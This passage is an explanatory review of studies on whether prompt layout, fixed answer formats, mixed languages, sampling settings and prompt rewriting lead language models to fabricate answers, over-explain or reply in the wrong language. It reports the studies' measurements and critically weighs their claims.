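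How much a user loses in practice is uncertain, because a language model played the user in Laban's experiment and few people reveal exactly one fact per message. The loss also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and found that spreading a question over several messages lowered scores by only 1.5 points out of 100 with the document search turned off. These experiments also score whether the final answer or program is right, and an assumption about how many snowballs melt can make a sum wrong even if the model invents no source, person or event.

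## Experiments that change the layout and the required answer format

Researchers test whether a prompt's layout matters by keeping the words and changing the separators, order, headings or markup (symbols that show how a text is organized). Most of these experiments measured accuracy, but one counted invented facts and found none in any layout. Requiring the answer in a fixed format is riskier, because some models invent an entry when a form has no place for "unknown". One of these models almost always reported that it lacked the data when it answered in ordinary prose.

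### Separators, spaces and markup

Layout's reputation for making a big difference comes from tests of older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitals, colons and line breaks around labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:" in 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tried ten layouts per task and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, but one LLaMA 2 model's accuracy varied by as much as 76 points. A layout that worked well for one model didn't necessarily work well for another.

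*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares how OpenAI's models perform when given the same content as plain text, as Markdown (which uses symbols such as # for headings), and in the data formats JSON and YAML. The table shows results for one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Task | Model | Best layout | Worst layout |
|---|---|---|---|
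| Exam questions | GPT-3.5 | JSON, 59.7% | Markdown, 50.0% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | Markdown, 81.3% | JSON, 77.8% |
| Writing short programs | GPT-3.5 | JSON, 59.8% | Plain text, 40.2% |
| Writing short programs | GPT-4 | Plain text, 76.2% | JSON, 22.0% |

On both tasks, JSON was the best layout for GPT-3.5 and the worst for GPT-4. He et al. conclude that larger models are less affected by changes of layout, although GPT-4 had the largest gap between layouts here.

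Gaps this large may come partly from the scoring, which Hua and colleagues found can greatly exaggerate sensitivity to wording. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions to four older models in five templates. Accuracy varied by an average of 2 points for the largest model, a version of Qwen, and by 76 points for Phi-4. One template asked for JSON without Markdown, but Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with the Markdown symbol for a code block. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies and counted the rest as wrong. Mehta also cut off every reply at 24 tokens, which left little room for replies to the template that asked for reasoning before the answer.

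Newer commercial models are much less sensitive to stray symbols. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the start and end of multiple-choice prompts. It also damaged the words, for example with typos or by running them together. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six tests.

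| Model | Symbols around the prompt | Damaged words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

These figures probably overstate the typical loss, because each is the worst result from several changes and the researchers ran each prompt only once. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Even so, stray symbols did far less harm to the two commercial models than damaged words did.

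The most dramatic recent result involves worked examples, which few people include in a chat message. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 different characters as the separator between examples. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on exam questions with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and most separators must have given similar scores. *PromptPrism* (2025) found no significant difference between separators in its own test, but changing the order of a prompt's parts did have a significant effect.

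Tidier layouts don't reliably reduce errors. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) asked models to calculate how electricity flows through a grid, describing each problem in four formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was three times as large with JSON as with a narrative description. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error varied less across formats, and it did worst with the narrative.

Layout can also change which questions a model gets wrong without changing how many. *Rethinking Hallucinations* varied the structure of prompts in a medical benchmark designed to detect hallucination, for instance by shuffling the answer options. One older model's accuracy stayed at about 29%, but 52% of its answers changed. A user who gets a better answer after rearranging a prompt may therefore have been lucky with that question.

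### Layout and invented facts

Accuracy on such tests is a weak measure of fabrication. Eliav (2026) measured fabrication directly in *Prompt Design at Scale*. A program generated a long reference work about imaginary star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. Eliav presented the same facts in Markdown, plain lines, continuous prose and tables. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then answered questions about facts in the text and about facts missing from it.

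The models gave 5,760 replies to questions about facts missing from the text, split equally among four layouts, and never invented an answer. With texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, they also correctly answered 98% to 100% of the questions whose answers were in the text, so they weren't simply declining everything. This is good evidence that layout doesn't cause fabrication with supplied texts of that length, but it doesn't cover questions that a model has to answer from memory.

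Layout began to matter when the text was very long. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts when they were in plain lines and 82% to 87% in the other layouts. But at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with plain lines, finding 87% of the facts, compared with 67% in Markdown or prose. In three-quarters of its failures with Markdown at that length, Sonnet replied that it had too little information rather than giving a false answer.

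Eliav also tested prompts that set many rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. With ten rules, the models followed all of them in 59% to 94% of essays, depending on the model. With 80 rules they almost never did, whichever layout Eliav used. The number of rules mattered much more than their layout. Eliav suggests splitting long lists of rules across several messages but didn't test this. Laban and colleagues found that spreading a request over several messages can lower accuracy.

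### Asking for the answer in a fixed format

People also use "structured" for prompts that specify the answer's format. *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (Cohen, 2024) describes an early experiment by Abel Salinas and Fred Morstatter at the University of Southern California. Across 11 classification tasks, specifying an output format changed at least 10% of ChatGPT's answers. Overall accuracy was highest, by one percentage point, when the prompt didn't specify a format.

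*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer models with questions in mathematics, science and logic. Six downloadable models lost between 1 and 7 points of accuracy on average when the prompt asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Three recent commercial models gained 1 to 3 points. Most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt requested the format, even without software that forces valid JSON by blocking any token that would break the format. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

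A correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models whose output matched the required structure more than 97% of the time filled in 17% to 31% of the values incorrectly. Those errors include both misread and invented values. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well models copy data out of documents, more usefully distinguishes omissions, where the model leaves out a value, from hallucinations, where the model supplies a value and the document has none.

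### Forms that require an answer

A prompt's structure can supply information or require an answer. A "Replies" section containing people's replies to a post gives the model text to work from, whereas an empty "Sentiment" field only requires it to write something.

In *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), answers to prompts improved with a checklist scored 7.50 out of 8 for quality, compared with 5.67 for answers to the raw prompts. A checklist reminds people to add what they left out, so the gain probably comes more from the extra information than from the neater arrangement. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) shows how to separate these two effects. Its JSON template asks for a list of known values and a check of each step, and a control prompt asks for the same content in ordinary prose.

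Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when a form requires information that nobody has supplied. In one example, a social media post has 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the prompt doesn't include the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people reacted. Usman asked for the answer in three ways:

- In free text, the model writes two to four sentences and can say that it hasn't seen the replies.
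- In a form with a way out, it can enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty.
- In a form with required fields, it has to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name several themes and quote a typical reaction.

Thirteen models answered questions about 40 such posts. A program counted any concrete entry in the forms as fabrication, and a judge model scored the free text.

| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
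|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other downloadable models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 could answer in free text, 98% of its answers included a statement that it had no data on the replies. When the form required an answer, it made one up all 40 times. For example, it called the reaction "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never been shown. The 12,400 likes can't show what the replies were about, though they are arguably some evidence of a favorable reaction. The difference between the two formats is far too large to come from the judge's mistakes in scoring the free text.

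The form made much less difference for most of the other models, because they already made up reactions in free text. Across all 13 models, the average fabrication rate was 75% in free text and 85% with required fields. Haiku fabricated less with the required fields because it refused to fill in the form all 40 times and explained why. Opus broke the required format in 39 of 53 runs. Such refusals are honest, but they can crash a program that expects a completed form.

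Adding "insufficient evidence" as an answer option is easy, but its effect varied by model. GPT-5.5 chose it every time and Opus nearly always did, but Sonnet seldom did. Among the nine downloadable models, the option reduced Gemma 4 26B's fabrication rate from 100% to 60%, while the other eight still fabricated at least 92% of the time. Usman's claim that all nine ignored the option is therefore slightly too strong.

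Telling the model not to guess was less reliable. Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the task with free-text answers, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. It stopped fabrication in Phi-4, which left every field empty. Usman ran this test only ten times per model, so the test could have missed a small effect.

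The type of field also matters, because a model can write a disclaimer in a text field but not in a fixed list without an "unknown" option. In a second set of tests, a customer had phoned a support line but the prompt contained no transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment such as "frustrated" for all 20 customers, but in the quotation field it wrote that no quote was available and never made one up. These results contradict the claim in Usman's summary that the model "quotes customers it never heard".

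The three Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format. When the prompt included a transcript, they and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing the forms out of general caution. However, Sonnet had usually invented reactions to the social media posts, so a model that doesn't fabricate answers on one form may do so on another.

Some developers tell models to fill gaps. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, gives models rules for required fields whose values they can't find. If the field has a list of allowed values and no default, the model must enter the first value on the list. For ordinary text, it must enter a row of # symbols, which readers can recognize as a placeholder. But the first value on a list looks like real data, so readers can't tell from the finished form that the model found nothing.

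A clear, well-organized chat message can ask for much the same content as Usman's form, such as "the overall mood, three main complaints and a typical quote." Usman tested only JSON forms, so it is unknown how often such a message has the same effect. A model can more easily add a disclaimer in a chat. But Dasu and colleagues found that models hallucinated more when asked for internal documentation than when asked quick questions, which suggests that even a request in plain English can discourage a model from saying that something doesn't exist.

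## Unrequested explanations and answers in the wrong language

Users also blame careless prompts for long-winded replies and replies in the wrong language, though both kinds of reply can be accurate. Some models write long replies to nearly empty prompts, but many also over-explain clear requests. Mixing two languages in one prompt often produces a reply in the language the user didn't expect. None of the experiments described below tested whether bad grammar causes either problem.

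### How to measure an unrequested explanation

Excess length is easier to measure than unwanted explanation. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 English prompts that need only a short reply, a set they call YapBench. For each one they wrote the shortest reply that would still be correct and clear, and then calculated:

excess length = characters in the model's reply − characters in the shortest sufficient reply

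A reply shorter than this baseline scores zero. The shortest sufficient reply to the question about the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize is "1911", so "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." would score 49. A score of around 50 may therefore mean only that the model answered in a full sentence.

Sixty of the prompts, such as "help", "42" or a row of dots, contain almost no information. The baseline for these is a brief acknowledgment or a question like "Could you clarify your question?" Another 126 are simple factual questions, and 118 are requests for a single line of code. The table shows the median number of excess characters for six of the models.

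| Model | Nearly empty prompt | Factual question | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 |

The full list has 76 entries, with some models appearing twice because the researchers ran them with reasoning on and off. In 48 of the 76, the median excess was higher for nearly empty prompts than for factual questions. This is weak evidence about careless writing, because nearly empty prompts such as "42" aren't badly written versions of the factual questions. The measure also doesn't distinguish explanations from other text, so an excess of 200 characters could be a clarifying question followed by a list of things the model can help with.

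Models sometimes respond with an explanation the user didn't request. Given the prompt "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed facts about Douglas Adams, the element molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking whether the user had a question in mind. GPT-5.2 gave one fact and asked for context.

Clear requests can draw long explanations too. When asked for the Git command that displays the state of a project's files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two-word command, explained what it shows, and added sample output and several variations. Newer models aren't much wordier than older ones. The correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Reasoning had no consistent effect. Turning it on halved the overall score of DeepSeek V3.2, tripled that of Qwen Plus and left that of Claude Opus 4.5 almost unchanged.

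Extra text also gives a model more chances to say something false. When asked to name the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger than Mercury. The question was short and clear, and a grader who checked only the answer would have marked the reply correct. Borisov and colleagues reprint the reply as an example of wordiness, but they didn't check replies for accuracy, so their results don't show how often extra text contains mistakes.

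### Why models write more than they need to

One possible cause is uncertainty. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words and told the models to be as concise as possible. The researchers counted any reply longer than three tokens as verbose, a much stricter standard than most users would apply. GPT-4o was verbose 29% of the time on average across five sets of questions. The 50% in the paper's summary comes from just one set, which asks about books and film scripts.

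Verbose replies were less accurate. On average, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply was 12 percentage points higher for concise replies. Extra words can't lower this score, so the gap isn't a penalty for length. Model uncertainty also tended to be higher for longer replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when no informative next token stands out, a model may pick a safer but emptier one, such as the start of a restated question, and then has to finish the sentence.

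This is a correlation, though, and a hard question could make a model both uncertain and wordy. The results make wordiness a weak warning sign of a wrong answer, but they don't show that a messy prompt causes either, because the researchers never changed how a question was written.

Training may also reward length, because developers train chat models partly on ratings of their replies. Borisov and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT-4, or a program trained to predict human ratings, scored longer replies higher even when they were no more useful. In one of these studies, GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones on problems that needed no calculation. But Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 favored shorter summaries.

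A long reply is sometimes a sensible way to cover several readings of a question. If someone asks in which year "she" won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a list of all eight women with their years contains the right answer whomever the user meant. It would be more useful than a confident "1911" and quicker than a clarifying question, which models seldom ask. Listing several possibilities can also be a way to hedge a guess. One model in the study by Zhang and colleagues answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear. The correct answer was bunny costumes, so the reply listed the right animal alongside two wrong ones.

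The YapBench results suggest that the cause differs between models. Sonnet's long replies to one-line coding requests are more plausibly a habit from training than a response to uncertainty or ambiguity, because the tasks are easy and clear. GPT-5 adds almost nothing to factual answers but a lot to its replies to nearly empty prompts, which looks more like a response to missing information. In its reasoning before answering the prompt "1", DeepSeek V3.2 noted that the message might be a mistake and that it could ask for clarification, but settled on offering facts about the number in order to be helpful. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determined a reply, but this example fits the idea that the model had learned to provide something rather than ask.

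### Replies to users who say who they are

Adding information to a prompt can make the reply longer. Sadi and colleagues gave five models 50 harmless medical questions, either alone or after an opening such as "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this" or "As a physician, I need to know". Replies averaged 188 words when the user stated no identity, 259 for patients, and 268 for physicians and for pharmacology researchers. All five models gave their shortest replies when the user stated no identity. The difference between patients and physicians could easily be due to chance.

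These averages amount to an increase of 38% to 43%, but the paper reports 45% to 47%. The higher figures probably come from its statistical model, which uses the logarithm of the word count, so a rise from 50 to 100 words counts the same as one from 300 to 600. The language model affected reply length more than the stated identity did, since the average reply to an anonymous user ranged from 70 words for one model to 326 for another.

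Sadi and colleagues didn't include a neutral opening sentence as a control, so the longer replies may be a response to any extra context rather than to the user's identity. They also measured only length, and the extra text may have been useful. The probe does show that the barest version of each question got the shortest reply, whereas we would expect it to get the longest if a lack of context always invited explanation. But every version was well written, so the probe doesn't show whether a model infers who is writing from their mistakes and adjusts the length of its reply.

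### How to measure language confusion

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, created the Language Confusion Benchmark, which researchers still use. It has 2,600 prompts in 15 languages to which a model should reply in the same language, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in another language. A model can write the whole reply in the wrong language, switch for some lines, or insert single words. A program identifies the language of each line, and the researchers then calculate two rates:

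line pass rate = replies with every line in the right language ÷ all replies

word pass rate = replies with no words in the wrong language ÷ replies that passed the line test

A reply that is entirely in the wrong language fails the line test. The word pass rate can be misleading by itself because it leaves out those failures. Suppose a model gets 100 prompts in Arabic, answers 99 in English and answers one entirely in Arabic. Its line pass rate is 1%, but its word pass rate is 100%. The researchers therefore also combine the two:

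combined pass rate = 2 × line pass rate × word pass rate ÷ (line pass rate + word pass rate)

This formula, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two rates and gives about 2% here.

The word test misses some errors. For languages with their own script, such as Arabic or Japanese, it detects only English words. For languages in the Latin alphabet, it detects only characters from other scripts, so it would miss a Spanish word in a French reply.

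Later papers measure confusion differently, so rates from different papers may not be comparable. The benchmark fails a reply for a single line or word in the wrong language, while *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) also applies a graded measure. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) calculates the share of tokens and of lines in the wrong language. *TLPO* (2026) scores its models twice, once treating English as neutral and once counting any unrequested English as confusion. This choice matters because some English is normal in many languages, such as the abbreviation "AI" in Japanese.

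The table shows line pass rates for five of the models that Marchisio and colleagues tested.

| Model | English prompts | Average for prompts in 15 languages | English prompts asking for another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Command R+ | 100% | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 46.0% | 30.3% |

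None of the 12 models in the study scored below 98.5% on ordinary English prompts, so people who wrote entirely in English were very unlikely to get a reply in another language, even from models that did badly on other prompts. Llama 3 often replied in English to people writing in other languages. It never passed the line test in Korean and passed only 31% of the time in German.

### Very short prompts and complicated ones

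A very short prompt may not show which language the user speaks. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so a model that receives only that word has to guess. Marchisio and colleagues grouped prompts by length and found no clear pattern, but their results don't cover one-word messages. They had removed any prompt that a single word or phrase could answer, and even the set with the shortest prompts had a median length of nine words. YapBench includes many one-word messages but measures only the length of replies.

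Complex requests caused more language confusion. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, GPT-4o passed the line test about 97% of the time on two sets of fairly simple prompts and 82% on a set of complex ones, such as requests with several steps. The position of the language instruction also mattered. Command R passed about 85% of the time when a separate sentence such as "Reply in Turkish" came at the beginning or end, but only 69% when the instruction was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean". A tidier prompt seems to help here, although the prompts with separate instructions may also have been easier in other ways.

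### Prompts that mix two languages

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. It isn't bad grammar, but it can make it unclear which language the reply should be in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found 335 conversations in a public chat collection in which users mixed Korean and English. Users specified the reply language in only 45 of them (13%).

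To test how models choose a reply language, the researchers had GPT-4o insert Korean noun phrases into English questions and English ones into Korean questions. One example is "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?", which asks about warm-up sets in exercise. Native speakers of both languages said which language they would expect in reply, and the researchers kept the prompts on which at least two speakers agreed. The expected language was the one that supplied the sentence's grammar. Oh and colleagues later added Chinese and Indonesian but did not ask people which language they expected. The table shows how often each model replied in the expected language.

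| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with some Korean | 21.5% | 20.2% | 71.7% |
| English with some Chinese | 8.8% | 36.5% | 79.4% |
| English with some Indonesian | 16.9% | 41.6% | 44.4% |
| Korean with some English | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Chinese with some English | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Indonesian with some English | 97.4% | 99.5% | 97.9% |

When an English question contained a few words of another language, GPT-5.1 and Gemini usually replied in that language, but they hardly ever replied in English to a Korean, Chinese or Indonesian question with some English words. The people who judged the prompts rated a reply in the wrong language as at least uncomfortable for more than 92% of them. The models' choice is understandable, because someone who writes Korean words in an English question can presumably read Korean, but these judges knew the second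 language only at a basic level.

The language of the models' replies depended on superficial features of the prompt. The larger the share of Korean characters, the more likely the reply was to be in Korean. The language of the last word also had a strong effect, while that of the first word had none. When a prompt stated which language to reply in, every model used it almost every time, so the errors came from selecting the wrong language rather than from an inability to write in the expected one.

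Telling the models which language to reply in was more reliable than giving them a general rule. When Oh and colleagues told models to reply in the language that supplies the sentence's grammar, Gemini's pass rate on English questions with some Korean rose to 96.5%, but Qwen's fell to 26.0%. Asking the models to decide on a language before answering often made the results worse, because they chose the wrong language and then usually answered in it.

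Replies in the right language sometimes contained words from a third language. In one Korean reply, the model OLMo wrote part of the word for "colonialism" in Cyrillic letters. Such intrusions affected 0.2% of replies from the original version of OLMo, but 7.8% after developers had trained it on instructions and preferences. The meaning of a reply can remain correct despite these intrusions.

### Instructions and pasted text in different languages

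When someone pastes an English article into a chat and gives an instruction in Korean, the right language for the reply depends on the task. The people Oh and colleagues consulted expected a summary or an answer in the language of the instruction, but an edited or continued text in the language of the original. Across such prompts, each of the five models replied in the expected language 58% to 68% of the time on average. As with mixed sentences, they did worse when they should have replied in English.

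Foreign text can also affect a reply when it has nothing to do with the question. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) began each of 500 English trivia prompts with a Hindi sentence telling the model to ignore it as irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B still used Hindi script in 58% of its replies, while four other small models did so in at most 1.2%. A Chinese sentence never made Llama reply in Chinese characters.

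The Hindi sentence probably caused a small increase in Llama's errors, but most of the apparent rise in hallucination came from correct answers written in Hindi script. The share of replies that neither matched the answer key nor declined to answer rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. The key was in English, so a reply that correctly named Colombia in Hindi script counted as wrong. Of the questions that Llama had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, 148 now drew a reply in Hindi script, and 120 of those replies were still correct. Counting those 120 as correct lowers the rate to 47.0%.

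The other four models mostly reacted by declining more questions. Qwen 2.5 3B declined 35% of the questions without the Hindi sentence and 73% with it. When the researchers instead added an unrelated English paragraph from Wikipedia, the five models declined 42% to almost 100% of the questions, perhaps because they looked for the answer in the paragraph. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may handle stray text better. But the experiment shows why pasting too much into a prompt may lead a model to decline a question rather than invent an answer.

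### Sampling settings

A switch can also come from the way a program picks tokens. Developers can adjust the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of the next token more or less predictable. The model first gives each token a score, and the program then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = *e*^(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ sum of *e*^(score ÷ temperature) over all tokens

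The lower the temperature, the larger the gaps between the probabilities. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens, choosing only among the most probable ones whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 75%. Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which a model continues "the quick brown" and one of the five candidates is the Chinese word for "fox".

| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 0.3 | Probability at temperature 1 |
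|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 77.5% | 36.5% |
| dog | 0.20 | 12.4% | 21.0% |
| cube | −0.10 | 4.6% | 15.6% |
| 狐狸 | −0.20 | 3.3% | 14.1% |
| after | −0.30 | 2.3% | 12.8% |

At a temperature of 0.3, "fox" alone exceeds 75%, so the program never picks the Chinese word. With the same prompt at a temperature of 1, it takes four words to reach 75%. The Chinese word is one of them, and its chance of being picked is 14.1 ÷ 87.2, or about 16%.

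The effect also appeared in a real model, Command R. Its word pass rate, averaged over six languages with non-Latin scripts, fell from 97.2% when it always chose the most probable token to 86.5% at a temperature of 1. In Japanese, the rate fell to 74.5%. The line pass rate hardly changed, so a high temperature mainly added stray words.

Marchisio and colleagues also examined 15 replies to Chinese prompts and found nine places where the model had switched to English. At these points the model was choosing among 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. A badly written prompt could make a switch more likely if it made the model less certain about its next token, but the researchers didn't test this.

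### Training in the user's language

The large differences between models come mostly from training. After pretraining, Llama 2 70B passed the line test 98.5% of the time in six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese. The version trained further to follow instructions passed only 6.0% of the time. It could still write in those languages, but it had probably learned to reply in English from examples that were mostly in English.

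Marchisio and colleagues tested this explanation by training the pretrained version of Command R. Training on English examples lowered its line pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while training on a mixture that was still 90% English raised it to 98.3%. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that Llama 3 8B often switched to English, but a version with multilingual training and the model's successor, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never did. Users of a model with this weakness can't fully make up for it by writing more carefully, because perfectly written prompts get English replies too.

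### Hard questions and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can switch languages in either part. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave eight models mathematics problems in eight languages and at four difficulty levels, and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The table shows how a small DeepSeek model's results changed between the two lowest difficulty levels.

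| Language | Reasoning in the right language | Answer in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 98.1% → 0.5% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 85.3% → 1.6% | 4.5% → 35.7% |

On the harder problems, the model almost completely stopped using the requested language, yet it solved more of them than of the easy ones. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that it did better by switching to a language it handles well. The researchers didn't give the model the same problem in both languages, so the gain may have other causes. But the results show that a reply in the wrong language can be more likely to be right.

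Such collapses mainly affected languages that are rarer in training data or use a non-Latin script. The same DeepSeek model stayed fairly consistent in Chinese and Russian. A larger Qwen model never reasoned in Arabic, even on the easiest problems, but on the hardest problems it wrote at least 90% of its answers in the requested language for each of the eight languages. Users who see only the answer may therefore not notice that the model reasoned in another language.

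### Faults in the hardware

Memory errors can also make a model mix languages. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, simulated such errors by randomly flipping some of the bits that store a model's parameters. At low error rates, models solving mathematics problems mostly made logical mistakes. At intermediate rates, some replies mixed languages such as English and Chinese or ended too early, and at high rates the models produced nonsense.

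This is unlikely to explain an ordinary user's experience, because many of the simulated error rates were far above those of protected memory in data centers. But it shows that the language of an answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. To find out whether the wording is responsible, a user would have to send the original prompt and a corrected version several times each, preferably in new chats.

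### Bad grammar in a single language

None of these studies tested whether misspelt or ungrammatical prompts change the length or language of the reply. The typo experiments described earlier scored the model's accuracy or its medical advice instead. They therefore provide no direct evidence that bad grammar makes a model over-explain or switch languages, but they don't rule it out.

Indirect evidence suggests that ungrammatical English doesn't cause answers in the wrong language. Oh and colleagues found that the language of a model's reply depends largely on the script and the last word of the prompt, and a sentence like "since two days I have pain" has only English words in English letters. But people who are still learning English may also use a word from their own language when they don't know the English one, or paste in text that isn't in English. Either can change the language of the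 reply, and the user could easily blame their grammar because the mistakes and the foreign words come in the same message.

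## Studies that rewrite the prompt before the model answers

If bad wording makes a model hallucinate, repairing the wording should make it hallucinate less. Researchers test this by having a program rewrite each prompt and comparing the model's answers to the two versions. But a rewrite can also add information or change the question, and then a better answer is only weak evidence that the original wording caused the hallucination.

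In an example from *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026), the question "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sufide [sic] used in?" is rewritten to ask which part of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers usually operate in. The rewrite corrects the spelling, but it also changes the question, so that "infrared" is now a complete answer and the name of a type of laser no longer is.

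Rewriting can add invented details to a prompt. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models restated patients' accounts of their illness in a clinical style before answering questions about them. Of the rewrites, 34% included an age that the patient hadn't mentioned, typically off by eight years. In two sets of accounts, 29% and 19% of the rewrites contained a vital sign, lab result or dose that wasn't in the original. Accuracy still rose by an average of 2.2 points for the 11 models that could follow the procedure, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that the rewrite was faithful.

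### A study of customer messages and its press coverage

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), a study of rewriting, did not measure hallucination, but news coverage in October 2025 presented it as evidence that careless users cause hallucinations. The study compared how customers write to human agents and to chatbots, using about 13,000 messages to human agents and 1,357 to chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

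| Quality | Score in messages to humans, compared with messages to chatbots | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 5.3% higher | Yes |
| Politeness and formality | 14.5% higher | Yes |
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.4% higher | Yes |
| Informativeness | 0.5% lower | No |
| Clarity of the request | 0.5% lower | No |
| Strength of emotion | 0.9% lower | No |

Customers were blunter with chatbots than with humans but gave both about as much information, so the differences were in surface errors and informal style. These differences were small. If messages to chatbots averaged 3 for grammar, messages to humans would have averaged about 3.16.

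Zhang and Yu then tested Mistral-7B, a small model, on intent classification, which means choosing from a fixed list the label that best fits what a customer wants. They trained it on the messages to human agents and tested it on the messages to chatbots. They also trained versions on the same training messages after Claude had made them terser or more elaborate. In the paper's example, a polite request for help with flights and hotels becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?"

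| Change | Accuracy relative to the original model |
|---|---|
| Trained on terse rewrites only | 2.6% lower |
| Trained on elaborate rewrites only | 1.8% lower |
| Trained on the originals and both kinds of rewrite | 2.9% higher |
| Original training, but customers' messages rewritten before classification | 1.9% lower |

Variety in the training data helped, although the combined set was also larger, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples. For the last row, Claude rewrote every message that scored 2 or less for grammar, politeness or vocabulary to resemble a message to a human agent. Zhang and Yu suggest that the result fell by 1.9% because the rewriting removed subtle clues to what the customer wanted. They publish only relative changes, but the fall can't amount to more than 26 of the 1,357 messages. They don't report whether it was statistically significant.

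If anything, this result counts against the popular belief, since tidier messages didn't improve the model's accuracy. But it is weak evidence either way, because the study measured wrong labels rather than invented facts and tested a specialized classifier rather than a chat assistant. Zhang and Yu also didn't report how well the model classified messages to human agents, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot style lowered accuracy.

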